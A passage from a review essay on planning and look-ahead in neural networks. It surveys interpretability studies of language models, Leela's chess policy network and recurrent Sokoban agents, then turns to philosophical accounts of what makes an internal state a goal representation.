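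The researchers first applied the test to the carrot couplet. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit," and no group of features passed. Features promoting "habit" affected the output only at the last token, so the researchers concluded that the model had probably improvised. In experiments on the same small model, Jacopin also found no sign that it planned a rhyme at the line break.

The results on code were mixed. Of 60 short programming tasks that the instruction-tuned model (a version trained further to follow instructions) could solve, the researchers classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and left the other 36 unclassified. Some cases were ambiguous because the later token already appeared in the prompt, or because steering turned the output into nonsense.

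The clearest example comes from a task that requires sorting pairs by their second value, which is item 1 in Python because Python counts from zero. After writing the name of the list, the model normally adds a comma and an instruction to sort by item 1. A feature promoting "1" was active before the comma, and when the researchers suppressed it, the model closed the bracket instead of adding the comma. The comma is useful only if an instruction follows it, so this looks like preparation for writing the "1".

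Another example, in which the model had to find the nth tetrahedral number, is less convincing. The model used the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, and suppressing features that promote "2" made it switch to a different, incorrect method. Nainani and colleagues traced the plan for the "2" in "n + 2" back to the word "find" in the prompt. But "find" comes before the words that describe what to find, so the feature's activation there cannot depend on those words, and the feature cannot be part of a plan for this formula at that position.

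The researchers also compared the instruction-tuned model with its base version, which solved all 11 of the tasks classified as improvised but only 7 of the 13 classified as planned. They found planning features in the base model too, sometimes for the wrong token, and suggest that instruction tuning improves the choice of plan but does not create the ability to plan. The planned tasks may have been harder, and with so few tasks the difference could have other causes.

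### Grammar and longer horizons

Grammar requires "an" before "accountant", but a model that chooses "an" for this reason can still be planning. It is planning if it represents "accountant" first and uses that representation to choose the article. By Hanna and Ameisen's definition, the largest Qwen model plans in these cases.

This is a very limited form of planning, though, because the model has only two articles to choose from, and a stored link from each noun to its article would be enough. The test with frozen features shows that the link runs through other features, but the model could still be following two stored links in sequence. In this respect, it resembles the simulated player in the two-step task that worked out which screen was good and then followed a fixed rule to the matching symbol. Success with articles therefore does not show that a model can work out which words would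 lead to an arbitrary ending.

Hanna and Ameisen expect models to learn planning piecemeal, starting with cases that are common in their training text. They also suggest why planning over longer distances might develop slowly. During ordinary training, a model that fails to predict "an" still receives the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so its mistake does not affect the rest of the sentence. In reinforcement learning on a model's own output, the model has to continue from whatever it wrote, so its mistakes can affect what follows. Models trained heavily in this way may benefit more from planning than the small ones in these studies.

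Stored links become a less likely explanation when the chosen word is further ahead, because far too many seven-word lines could end in "rabbit" for a model to store a link to each. Nobody could build Block's table for the same reason. Distance alone doesn't show that the model worked back from the chosen word, since "had a recurring dream" could be a familiar phrase that the model reproduces as a whole. The forum post *axes of planning in llms partial lit review* accordingly lists reasoning back from an end goal separately from the time horizon.

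Researchers have begun to look beyond single words. *Internal Planning in Language Models* reports that models keep information about correct continuations they do not use, information that a system would need to compare alternatives. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) extends the question to events in stories, and distinguishes between decoding a future event and changing which events occur by steering. To meet the second condition for story events, a representation of a later event would have to make the model write earlier events that prepare for it, such as a character hiding a key that another character will find.

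## Look-ahead in chess networks

Look-ahead means using representations of later states or moves to choose the current move. A chess player looks ahead when she gives up a knight because she sees that her opponent will have to take it, which will let her give checkmate. Search would also require her to compare several such lines. Look-ahead differs from recognising a familiar pattern. A strong player might give up the knight because the sacrifice has worked in many similar positions, without thinking about the moves that follow.

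It is hard to tell which of these Leela's policy network does. The network processes the position only once, so it cannot try a move, see what happens and take it back, and it leaves no written record of the moves it considered. A bot that used a slightly smaller version of the network, with no search program, reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far better than most amateurs but below the best human players. Look-ahead could explain this strength, but so could stored patterns, since the network has about 100 million weights to store them in.

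### Choosing positions that simple rules get wrong

The claim that Leela looks ahead comes from Jenner and colleagues. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, which are positions where only one move keeps the player's advantage. Each puzzle comes with the best line of play for both sides. In this section, a "move" is one player's turn, so the third move in a line is the first player's second turn.

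To find puzzles that simple rules of thumb don't solve, the researchers used a much smaller chess network with 390,000 weights. They discarded any puzzle in which this network gave more than a 10% probability to any of the moves the player had to find. They also required Leela to give each of those moves at least 50%, and the small network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the reply was fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

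These puzzles are not typical of chess. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually because the opponent captures a piece the player has sacrificed. The effects described below were weaker in puzzles where the opponent replied on a different square, so they provide less evidence about Leela's play in ordinary positions.

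### One sacrifice, square by square

In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6 (squares are named by column letter and row number). Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn. White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. Leela scores each possible move using the final activations at the squares where the move starts and ends. Jenner and colleagues therefore guessed that if the network represents the rook move in advance, it does so at d4 or h4.

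The researchers tested this with activation patching, which needs a second, nearly identical position in which the knight move no longer works. A program tried a few hundred small changes to each puzzle, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece. It kept changes that reduced Leela's probability for the best move to below 10% but had little effect on the small network. In the knight puzzle, the change was at h6, in the same column as h4. They then ran Leela on the original position, replacing the activation at one square and one layer with the activation from the changed position.

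In an early layer, replacing the activation at h6 did the most damage to the knight move, as expected, because that is where the two positions differ. In the middle layers, h4 mattered most, and in the late layers, g6, where the knight lands. The middle layers therefore stored information that Leela needed for the knight move at h4, the square the rook would reach two moves later.

The same sequence appeared on average across all the puzzles. The researchers measured each effect as a fall in the log odds of the correct move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the move's probability. At layer 10, replacing the activation at the third move's destination lowered the log odds by 1.88, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect at any other square, excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, averaged 0.55.

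To find out how the information gets from h4 to g6, Jenner and colleagues examined Leela's 360 attention heads. Each head has 4,096 weights, one for every pair of squares, which set how much one square draws on the other. One head in layer 12 had a much larger effect than the rest. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest weight was the one that lets the first move's destination draw on the third move's destination. Setting this weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

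Another 78 heads mostly connect squares that are a knight, bishop or rook move apart. The researchers suspected that Leela uses these heads to compute what a piece could do after a later move. If the third move was a rook move, for example, they blocked everything the rook heads carried away from the move's destination square, except to the rook's starting square, so that the network could still represent the move. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they used, which all had lines longer than three moves. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

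In the final experiment, a probe was trained to predict the third move's destination from Leela's activations, given the first move's destination. On puzzles outside its training data, the probe was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights. The score is high partly because the puzzles were chosen so that Leela solves all of them and each has a nearly forced line, which usually leaves only one third move to predict.

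### Longer lines and alternative moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to longer lines and found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, which is the player's fourth. The evidence for the seventh move is weak, since patching its destination had a small effect and a probe for it did only slightly better than one trained on a random network. Patching the fifth move's destination had a clear effect in some types of puzzle and almost none in others.

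Much of this variation depended on where the moves landed. The effect of a later move was largest when the opponent had just captured on the square the player had moved to and the player then moved to a different square, as in the knight puzzle. It was smallest when the player moved to the square the opponent had just moved to, for example to recapture a piece. This pattern held for the third and fifth moves, and less clearly for the seventh. The head in layer 12 that Jenner and colleagues had identified was more important in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer was more important in lines that did not.

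Cruz also looked for signs that Leela considers more than one line. Only 609 of about four million Lichess puzzles were suitable. In these, Leela gave at least 30% probability to each of two first moves and high probability to a particular continuation of each. Disrupting the destination square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other.

This suggests that Leela can look ahead along two lines at once, but it is weak evidence of search. The probabilities of all the moves have to add up to one, so anything that makes one move less likely makes the others more likely, even if the network assessed each move separately. Cruz found that the layer-12 head carried information within each line but not noticeably between them. Leela may therefore compare the lines only in its final ranking of moves, which every policy network produces, including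 one that relies entirely on a cached policy.

### The case for stored patterns

A sceptic could accept all these measurements and still deny that Leela looks ahead. The knight sacrifice is a familiar combination, and Sandmann and colleagues analyse a near mirror image of it: Black moves a knight to g3, a pawn takes it, and a rook gives mate on h6. Leela could have stored a pattern for such positions, and h4 could be one of the squares it checks before recommending the knight move. The activation at h4 would then represent the current board, where the rook can reach h4, rather than a later board where it is already there.

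Most of Jenner and colleagues' results fit this account. Disrupting h4 would stop the network from recognising the pattern, a head would have to carry the result of the check from h4 to g6, and a probe could learn that this pattern goes with a rook move to h4. The choice of puzzles doesn't rule out stored patterns either, because Leela has more than 200 times as many weights as the small network and could store many patterns that the small one could not.

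The experiment on the knight, bishop and rook heads is harder to explain this way. When Leela receives the position, the piece that will make the third move has not yet reached its destination. Yet the network relies on what that type of piece could reach from that square, and hardly at all on what other types could reach from it. This makes sense if Leela is working out the consequences of the later move. A stored pattern could involve the same check, but the network would need many such patterns, each matched to the right piece. Patterns that detailed would specify which piece moves, where it goes and what it can do there, which is much of what look-ahead requires.

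Cruz found that the layer-12 head responds to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurs at moves one to three or three to five. This is evidence against Leela storing a separate pattern for each combination, but it does not rule out a general rule about captures that applies at any point in a sequence of moves. Cruz therefore concludes that the experiments cannot settle whether Leela is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

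The results for the opponent's reply are a problem for the look-ahead account. If Leela worked through the line one move at a time, disrupting the reply should make its choice of first move worse. But when the reply landed on a square not used by the other moves in the line, patching that square had little effect, even though a probe could read the reply from Leela's activations. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply does not make the first move look worse. Alternatively, Leela may have learned which third moves tend to follow which first moves and skip the reply in between, as a successor representation would.

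Unfamiliar positions could help separate the two accounts, since stored patterns should be less useful there. Cruz constructed positions in which either of two first moves would lead to mate on the player's next turn, a situation that none of the Lichess puzzles included. Leela did not always choose a mating line, even in fairly simple cases. In one position where it failed, the layer-12 head still attended mainly to the right squares, though weakly. When Cruz changed the position to make some competing rook moves less attractive, the head attended to the right squares much more strongly, and Leela preferred the mating moves. The failures suggest that Leela depends partly on familiarity, but a few handmade positions are not enough to tell how much.

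The experiments support a limited form of look-ahead, in which Leela uses information about what a piece could do after a later move. They don't show that Leela follows the game step by step, and they used positions chosen to make look-ahead likely.

### When look-ahead does not decide the move

Sandmann and colleagues studied puzzles that Leela gets wrong. They used a version of the logit lens, which applies a network's output stage to its intermediate activations, to see which move Leela would rank first at a given layer if the later layers added nothing. In some puzzles, Leela ranked the correct move first at an intermediate layer but not in its final output. They call these forgotten puzzles, and found 8,648 that met conditions similar to those used by Jenner and colleagues.

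In one example, Black can force mate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen. Leela instead assigns a higher probability to moving the queen to c8, which loses. The table gives the probability of each move at several layers.

| Move | First layer | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1 (wins) | 45.7% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen to c8 (loses) | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.07% | 2.4% | 37.0% |

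The network can identify the position as winning once the capture has been played. Leela has a second output that estimates the chances of winning. It gives Black a 99.8% chance after the capture and at most 0.3% after any other move.

The table alone does not show that Leela found the capture by looking ahead. The capture was already the most probable move after the first layer, and most of the remaining probability was on other queen captures. Leela may have just favoured captures at that stage and happened to be right.

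Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching gave a similar pattern, with somewhat smaller effects. A probe could predict the third move of the correct line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles that Leela solved. They counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's destination did more damage than 95% of patches at random squares. By this standard, it was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles they could test.

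They also measured how often the correct move depended on look-ahead. They used 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the correct move still ranked first just before the final layer. Removing the single weight in the layer-12 head that links the third move's destination to the first's meant that the correct move no longer ranked first in 29.9% of these puzzles. Removing all the head's other weights had this effect in 9.8%. When they removed both the single weight and the corresponding weight in a layer-13 head, the figure rose from 29.9% to 44.4%. Both of these figures are minimum estimates, because the information may also travel by other routes. Still, Leela may have ranked the correct move first for simpler reasons in many of the remaining puzzles.

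The researchers suggest that late layers favour safe play and so override these moves. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles require a sacrifice, and in 68% of them Leela instead chose a quiet move, meaning neither a capture nor a check. To test this, the researchers steered Leela at layer 13 to give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

The steering result supports their explanation, but it doesn't show that the recovered moves came from look-ahead. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering also solved about a third of the puzzles Leela had not solved at any layer. Steering towards aggressive moves will help in any puzzle where the answer is a sacrifice, whether or not the network has computed what follows.

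The override conflicts with Leela's training targets in these positions. Sandmann and colleagues ran the tree search that produces those targets, and on average it gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move. A preference for safe moves probably works well in most of the positions Leela trained on and carries over to rare ones where the safe move is wrong. The final layer still improves Leela's play overall. Without it, Leela would miss 23.3% of the puzzles it now solves, and its rating in the researchers' tournament would fall from 2268 to 1670.

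### Explaining the move on the board

In a forgotten puzzle, Leela represents the right continuation and uses it to raise the probability of the right first move, but plays a different move for other reasons. It is like the driver who has a plan but turns towards the office out of habit. Someone who assumed that the look-ahead mechanism controlled the output would predict Leela's move incorrectly. It would also be a mistake to conclude from the move alone that Leela had missed the win.

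The same caution applies when Leela finds the correct move, because a mechanism can make a move more likely without determining whether Leela plays it. Lowering the log odds by 1.5 takes a move from 50% to 18%, which could easily put another move ahead of it. But a move at 95% falls only to 81%, and Leela would still play it. Most of Jenner and colleagues' results are changes in log odds, so they show that look-ahead supports the correct move but not how often Leela would have played a different move without it.

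To show that look-ahead explains a particular move, researchers would have to disable the look-ahead in that position and see whether the move changes. When Sandmann and colleagues removed the layer-12 link in the puzzle with the queen capture, the probability of the capture fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. So the look-ahead affected Leela's output, but Leela would not have played the capture either way.

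## Building and comparing plans in Sokoban networks

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. The levels researchers mostly use have a playable area of eight by eight squares, with four boxes and four targets. One bad push can make such a level unsolvable even though the player can still make many moves, so a rule like "push the nearest box to the nearest target" often fails. *SokoBench* (2026) notes that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means that no known method solves every level without the work growing explosively as levels get larger.

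The chess experiments left it unclear whether Leela's network follows a line of play step by step or compares one line with another. The evidence from Sokoban is clearer, because researchers have worked out from one network's weights how it builds a route for a box and how it selects between two available routes.

### Judging planning from behaviour

The design of that network comes from *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019). Unlike other systems of the time, it has neither a planning routine nor a structure that imitates one. Its three layers keep a memory from one move to the next. The memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for each square. Before every move, the network runs through its three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. Its training was model-free. The network received rewards for putting boxes on targets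 and finishing levels, and a small penalty for each step, but it wasn't given the rules or any solutions.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour and looked for three signs of it. The first was generalisation. After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of levels it had not seen before, compared with 84% for a network designed to simulate future moves. When it trained on levels with four boxes and then faced seven, its performance fell by only 3.5%. The second sign was learning from limited data. When the network trained on 10,000 levels instead of 900,000, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the training levels, while the gap for a smaller version was 33.5 points. The third sign was a benefit from extra thinking time. When the researchers made the network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5%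 more medium-difficulty levels.

These signs rule out a table of memorised levels, but not habits that generalise well. Guez and colleagues asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that had learned to copy a planner almost perfectly. Such a network would count as planning if judged by its behaviour alone. Under the earlier definition, whether it counts depends on how it produces that behaviour.

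The benefit from extra time is the hardest sign to explain as habit, since a stored response should be available at once, but it has possible explanations besides comparing plans. Information in this network spreads mostly between neighbouring squares, so extra steps might only let one side of the board affect the other. A network can also take longer on larger problems without comparing any routes. The forum post *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a network that should take longer on larger mazes because it fills in the dead ends, back to each junction, until only the path is left.

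### Reading and changing the route

Two groups then looked inside networks of this design at about the same time. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained one with 1.29 million weights in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, and Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained another in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Both groups trained probes to predict, for every square, whether the agent would push a box off it later in the level and in which direction. Other probes predicted the agent's own movements. When drawn on the board as arrows, the box predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

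In Taufeeque and colleagues' network, the box probe predicted pushes 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Bush and colleagues checked that their probes were not solving the puzzle themselves. Each probe used only the 32 numbers stored at one square, and the probes did far better than similar ones given the board instead of the network's activations.

Both groups then changed the activations. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. In the activations, they marked the squares on the short route as ones the agent would never use, and added a single arrow at the start of the long route. Depending on the layer, the agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of the walking levels and 56% to 81% of the pushing levels.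 Random changes of similar size succeeded in 4% to 34%.

This is good evidence that the network does not simply map each board to a move, because the board had not changed. The researchers also supplied only the first arrow of the long route, so the network had to work out the rest. However, they had built these levels by hand to offer a simple choice. Taufeeque and colleagues used difficult standard levels and tried to redirect individual pushes. They succeeded 49% of the time on average, and 83% of the time when success in any alternative direction that did not obviously trap the box was enough. When they stopped interfering partway through a poor route, the network usually worked out a better one and followed it.

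As the network stands still for several steps, the routes that the probes predict grow longer and match its eventual moves more closely. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six extra steps raised the success rate by 4.7 percentage points. The network newly solved 6.9% of all levels and newly failed 2.2%. In the newly solved levels, it had been pushing its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have the extra steps.

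The network sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024), a summary of the same research, describes this as if the agent were "buying time". Three results support this interpretation. The predicted routes improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere. Forcing the network to wait for six steps removed about 75% of the circles that began early in a level. When the researchers trained new networks with a smaller penalty for waiting than for moving, those networks replaced much of their circling with waiting.

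Bush and colleagues require a planner to form plans, evaluate them and act on them. Their evidence was weakest on evaluation. They showed examples in which the network formed an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. They also saw routes growing both forward from boxes and backward from targets, which resembles bidirectional search, where a method works from the start and the goal at once until the two halves meet. But these examples don't show why the network replaced the route. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a number representing the value of each candidate plan, didn't find one, and concluded with low confidence that their network did not search.

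Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, also found that explaining how a network forms a plan is harder than reading the plan. They gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it planned, without showing them Bush and colleagues' results. The agents rediscovered an average of 8.33 of the 11 main findings. The agents did best on findings about what probes could read and worse on how plans formed, and they missed that plans grow from both ends.

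### How the network builds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used the weights of the 2024 network to explain much of that growth. The network's memory has 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. They found that 59 of these channels, which they called path channels, store parts of the route. In a "right" channel for boxes, for example, a high number on a square means that if a box is there, the agent will push it right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so the network can store two different pushes that start from the same square but happen at different times.

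To test these labels, the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, and the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced that share by 10.5%. The number of channels explains only part of the difference, since erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced the share by 41.3%.

The network builds routes with kernels, which are small grids of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. A kernel calculates a new number for a square from the current numbers on that square and its neighbours. The process has four parts, which overlap in time:

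1. Some kernels detect boxes and targets and write the first arrows beside them.
2. Extension kernels lengthen each route by one square at a time. A forward kernel turns "right" on one square into "right" on the next square along, and a backward kernel does the same in the opposite direction, starting from the target. Weaker kernels add turns, so routes tend to stay straight while they can.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. These stop a route from growing, and the extension kernels can carry them back along it, which erases a route that has reached a dead end.
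4. Where two directions compete on the same square, each reduces the other, and the stronger one survives. This is the winner-takes-all step.

Other channels copy the box's route, shifted to the squares where the agent has to stand, and add a path for the agent to get there. A final set of channels picks out the next move.

The third part is evaluation, which the earlier work could only illustrate. In one large level, a route growing back from the target ran into a wall, and negative numbers spread from the wall along the route until another branch could grow. When the researchers made the number at the wall positive, the network drew a route straight through the wall. They then made negative numbers positive at squares in 512 levels. This stopped the neighbouring part of the route from fading in 85% of cases in the channels for later moves, and in 49% of cases in the channels for the next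 few moves.

### Tracing one small level

The following level is a simplified version of one that the researchers used. The box starts at A and has to reach H.

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| A (box) | B | C |
| D | wall | E |
| F | G | H (target) |

The floor above and to the left of these nine squares is open, so the agent can get behind the box. The other two sides are walls. The agent can push the box down and then right, through D, F and G, or right and then down, through B, C and E. Both routes take four pushes.

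The box causes the network to write "down" and "right" on A. The target causes it to write "right" on G and "down" on E, because a box pushed that way from either square would land on H. The forward kernels then copy "down" from A to D and "right" from A to B. The backward kernels copy "right" from G to F and "down" from E to C, which completes both routes. Another forward step would also write "down" on F, but the wall below F produces a negative number that cancels it.

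The two routes now compete on A, where "down" and "right" are both active. Suppose their values are 0.6 and 0.5, and that each tick multiplies a direction's value by 1.5 and subtracts half of its rival's value. The values are 0.65 and 0.45 after one tick, 0.75 and 0.35 after two, and 0.95 and 0.15 after three. On the fourth tick, "right" falls below zero. The forward kernels carry this negative value to B and beyond, which clears the rest of the losing route.

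These numbers are invented, but the real network behaved similarly. Both routes were about equally active at first, with "down" slightly stronger because the weights slightly favour it. Within a few steps, "down" had suppressed "right". When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active, so the competition depends on those connections and not just on the network having to choose one move at the end.

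### When the longer route wins

In another level, a box could reach its target by a route of 13 squares or one of 7. The network would normally choose the shorter one. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote most of both routes into its memory before it started, leaving each two squares short of the target. The network completed both and then chose the 13-square route, which had reached the target with stronger activation. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter one two squares short, the network chose the shorter one.

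The routes were 13 and 7 squares long in both trials, so the network cannot have been choosing by total length. The researchers conclude that it favours whichever route connects soonest, and the second trial fits this. In the first trial, both routes had the same distance left to grow, so the choice depended on their strength. In ordinary play, a short route has fewer squares to fill and usually connects first. The network's preference for short routes therefore comes from how quickly routes grow, and the researchers found no part of the network that measures route length.

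This is evidence against planning for the shortest path, but not against planning in general. A woman who takes the first road she finds on a map to her friend's house has still planned her journey, even if comparing distances would have led her to a better plan with a shorter road. The result does show that the network chooses routes by a different standard from its training reward, which subtracted 0.1 for every step, so someone who knew only that reward would have predicted the wrong route.

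### Whether the network plans and searches

Planning requires representing an outcome and what leads to what, and choosing steps because of both. In Sokoban, the outcome is a box on a target. Some of the network's channels mark the targets, and the network builds routes backward from them. Whether that makes the target square a represented goal needs a separate argument.

The extension kernels encode what leads to what, such as that pushing a box right moves it one square to the right. The negative numbers at walls encode where that fails. Because the network applies the same kernels everywhere, it can combine these single steps into routes it has never seen. Bush and colleagues also showed examples in which walls appeared or disappeared during a level and the network changed its route. This is similar to swapping the passages in the maze, a change that neither a cached policy nor a successor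 representation can handle.

The interventions show that the network chooses its steps because of the route. Another experiment supports the account of how the network builds routes. The original network failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 by 15 squares, and its routes faded as they grew. Multiplying the weights that extend and maintain the routes by 1.2, without retraining, let the network solve zigzags of up to 25 by 25. A wrong account of what those weights do probably would not have led to this fix.

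The network also searches, at least in a limited sense. It generates more than one route for a box and holds them at the same time, and the routes compete before the agent commits to one. This goes beyond the evidence from the carrot couplet, where Claude had two candidate endings but may not have compared them. The finding also revises the low-confidence conclusion of 2024. Taufeeque and colleagues had looked for a separate value for each plan, but the later work suggests that the strength of a route's own activations serves as its value. The comparison is crude, since it reflects obstacles and how soon a route connects, but not how many moves the route would take.

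The evidence is stronger for how the network plans a route for a single box than for how it plans a whole solution. The researchers cannot yet explain how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, and small, seemingly irrelevant changes to a level can alter which route it picks. In one level, it kept alternating two boxes on the same target, removing one to make room for the other. It may therefore search for routes but not for the order in which to move the boxes, and finding that order is often what makes a Sokoban level hard.

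### What carries over to language models

These results show that a network can learn to plan through model-free training, without a built-in planning routine. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more networks of this design, so the finding does not depend on a single training run. But all five networks share features that make this particular mechanism easy to learn.

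The most important difference from a language model is the layout of the memory. Each square of the board has its own place in the network, so a kernel that passes activation to a neighbouring place resembles a box moving to a neighbouring square. A language model has no such map of the ways a sentence could continue. Sokoban also has four moves, fixed rules and the same kind of target in every level, and the network was trained only on Sokoban for two billion steps. The rules for which phrases can lead to "rabbit" are far more numerous and much less regular.

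The network also keeps its memory between moves and can continue improving a route while the board stays the same. A language model has only a fixed number of layers for each token, but this difference may matter less than it seems. Taufeeque and colleagues also tested a network with no memory between moves, so it had to plan its route afresh at each move. A probe could read that network's future box pushes almost as well, and its plan improved from layer to layer instead of from step to step. It solved 59% of medium levels, compared with 77% for the network with memory.

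Unlike language models, which first learn to predict existing text, the Sokoban network learned entirely from the results of its own moves. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a network that plays a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Grid*, tested several language models on 225 Sokoban levels with one to three boxes. Given the board as text and asked for the whole solution at once, GPT-6.1 solved 66% of the levels and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 80%. Both almost always predicted the result of a single move correctly, so Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the models' failures to difficulty planning over many moves. These tests, like Guez and colleagues', measure behaviour. They don't show whether the models worked out their solutions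 in written reasoning or in their activations, or whether anything inside them resembles the competing routes in the Sokoban network.

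## What makes an internal state a goal representation

The Sokoban network marks target squares in some of its channels and builds routes back from them. Whether it represents a goal in doing so depends on what a goal is, and researchers use the word for four different things:

1. The training objective is the quantity that training pushes a network to increase. For the Sokoban network, this was its total reward.
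2. An outcome that behaviour tends towards is something an observer can see from outside. The Sokoban network tends to finish levels.
3. An outcome described in the input reaches the network along with its task, like the target squares on the board or a user's request for a couplet.
4. A goal representation is an internal state that stands for an outcome and directs behaviour towards it.

A system can have any of the first three without a goal representation. A river tends towards the sea but represents nothing, and a language model that cannot rhyme can still receive a request for a rhyme. Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, uses "outcome-directedness" for accounts based only on behaviour, and "goal-directedness" for accounts that require internal representations. The difference matters when circumstances change, because a network that reaches an outcome because it represents that outcome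 internally should try another way when it meets a new obstacle. Changing the representation should also lead it to a different outcome.

### What a representation has to do

In 2007, the philosopher William Ramsey distinguished the question of what gives a representation its content, such as rabbits rather than hares, from the question of what a physical state has to do in a system to count as a representation at all. He called answering the second question the job description challenge. An interpretability researcher who labels a feature "rabbit" has proposed what its content is, but the feature might still do nothing that justifies calling it a representation.

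Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, draws two constraints from Ramsey's discussion. An account of representation should fit the things people ordinarily call representations, such as maps and memories, and it should be neither so strict that it excludes useful cases nor so loose that it includes almost everything. Ramsey thought scientists were often too loose, because they treated any state that responds reliably to something as representing it. By that standard, the immune system would represent infections because it responds reliably to them, but few people would say its job is to represent them.

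Ramsey's examples mostly carry information about the world, whereas Ward is interested in directive states, which shape what a system does. Millikan (1995) illustrates the difference with a grocery list. If the list is an inventory and doesn't match what is in the bag, the list is wrong. A goal representation is more like a shopping list, where a mismatch means that the contents of the bag are wrong.

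It can be hard to tell which kind a state is. In the small maze with rewards at X and Y, the cached value of 10 for going left could be an instruction to go left or a report that going left is worth 10. Butlin (2021) points out in *Directive Content* that philosophers have paid little attention to what determines the answer in such cases.

A directive state can also fail to represent anything. Ward uses the term "trigger" for a state that reliably produces one particular behaviour. For example, a motoneuron runs from the spinal cord to a muscle, and its firing makes the muscle more likely to contract. Describing the firing as a command to contract adds nothing to this explanation. Similarly, the heart's beating distributes oxygen, but it would be odd to say that the heart tells the blood to distribute it.

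### One outcome through different behaviours

Existing answers to Ramsey's challenge do not transfer easily to directive states. One popular answer is that a representation tracks something in the environment, but a shopping list can call for eggs that nobody has bought. Ward finds a better starting point in the view that perceptual states represent things partly because they stay constant while the stimulation varies. For example, a friend who is walking away still looks the same size, although the image on the retina shrinks.

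Ward proposes that directive representations produce a different kind of constancy, in which the outcome stays the same while the behaviour varies. A directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and could do so through different behaviours. For example, one state of a monkey's premotor cortex can make the monkey grasp with different combinations of fingers, depending on the object and where the hand starts. Similarly, a person who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden.

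The argument for this condition is that calling a state a goal representation should help explain what the system does. If a state always produces the same movement, a description of its causes and effects already explains everything it does, so the label adds nothing. But when the movements vary and the outcome stays the same, saying that the state represents the outcome identifies what the movements have in common. It also lets an observer predict what the system will do when its usual method fails.

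The state's contribution to the outcome has to be specific, which means roughly that small changes to the state lead to corresponding changes in the outcome. The brain states that keep a person balanced help her throw a ball, but they also help with many other actions, so they do not represent throwing. The condition also covers what the state could do, so a person who always grasps a cup the same way still represents grasping if she would use other fingers after an injury.

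### A rival account and three objections

Carolyn Price's 2001 account also requires goal representations to explain something, but they must explain why a behaviour was appropriate. A person may raise an arm to greet a friend or to block the sun, so explaining why it was appropriate on a particular occasion requires the goal the person represented, not just the function of arm-raising. The heart's pumping of blood always has the same function, so we can explain why it is appropriate without mentioning a goal.

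Price's text can be read in two ways. On the first reading, a system represents goals if its movements serve different functions on different occasions. Ward objects that a bacterium would then represent goals, however simple its internal workings, because it whips its tail to escape danger at one time and to reach food at another. The second reading adds that different internal states must prompt the same movement on those occasions. The bee's dance meets this condition, because dances for two locations can produce the same flight movement in different winds.

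This second reading makes internal states matter, but it still excludes some plausible cases. Ward imagines an animal with a single navigational state that brings it back to its birthplace, by swimming when in water and flying when in the air. Its movements always serve one function, so Price would say that it has no goal to represent. Ward's view that it does represent a goal seems better. The disagreement also matters for neural networks, because researchers often train a network on one task, and the narrowness of the task should not by itself rule out a represented goal.

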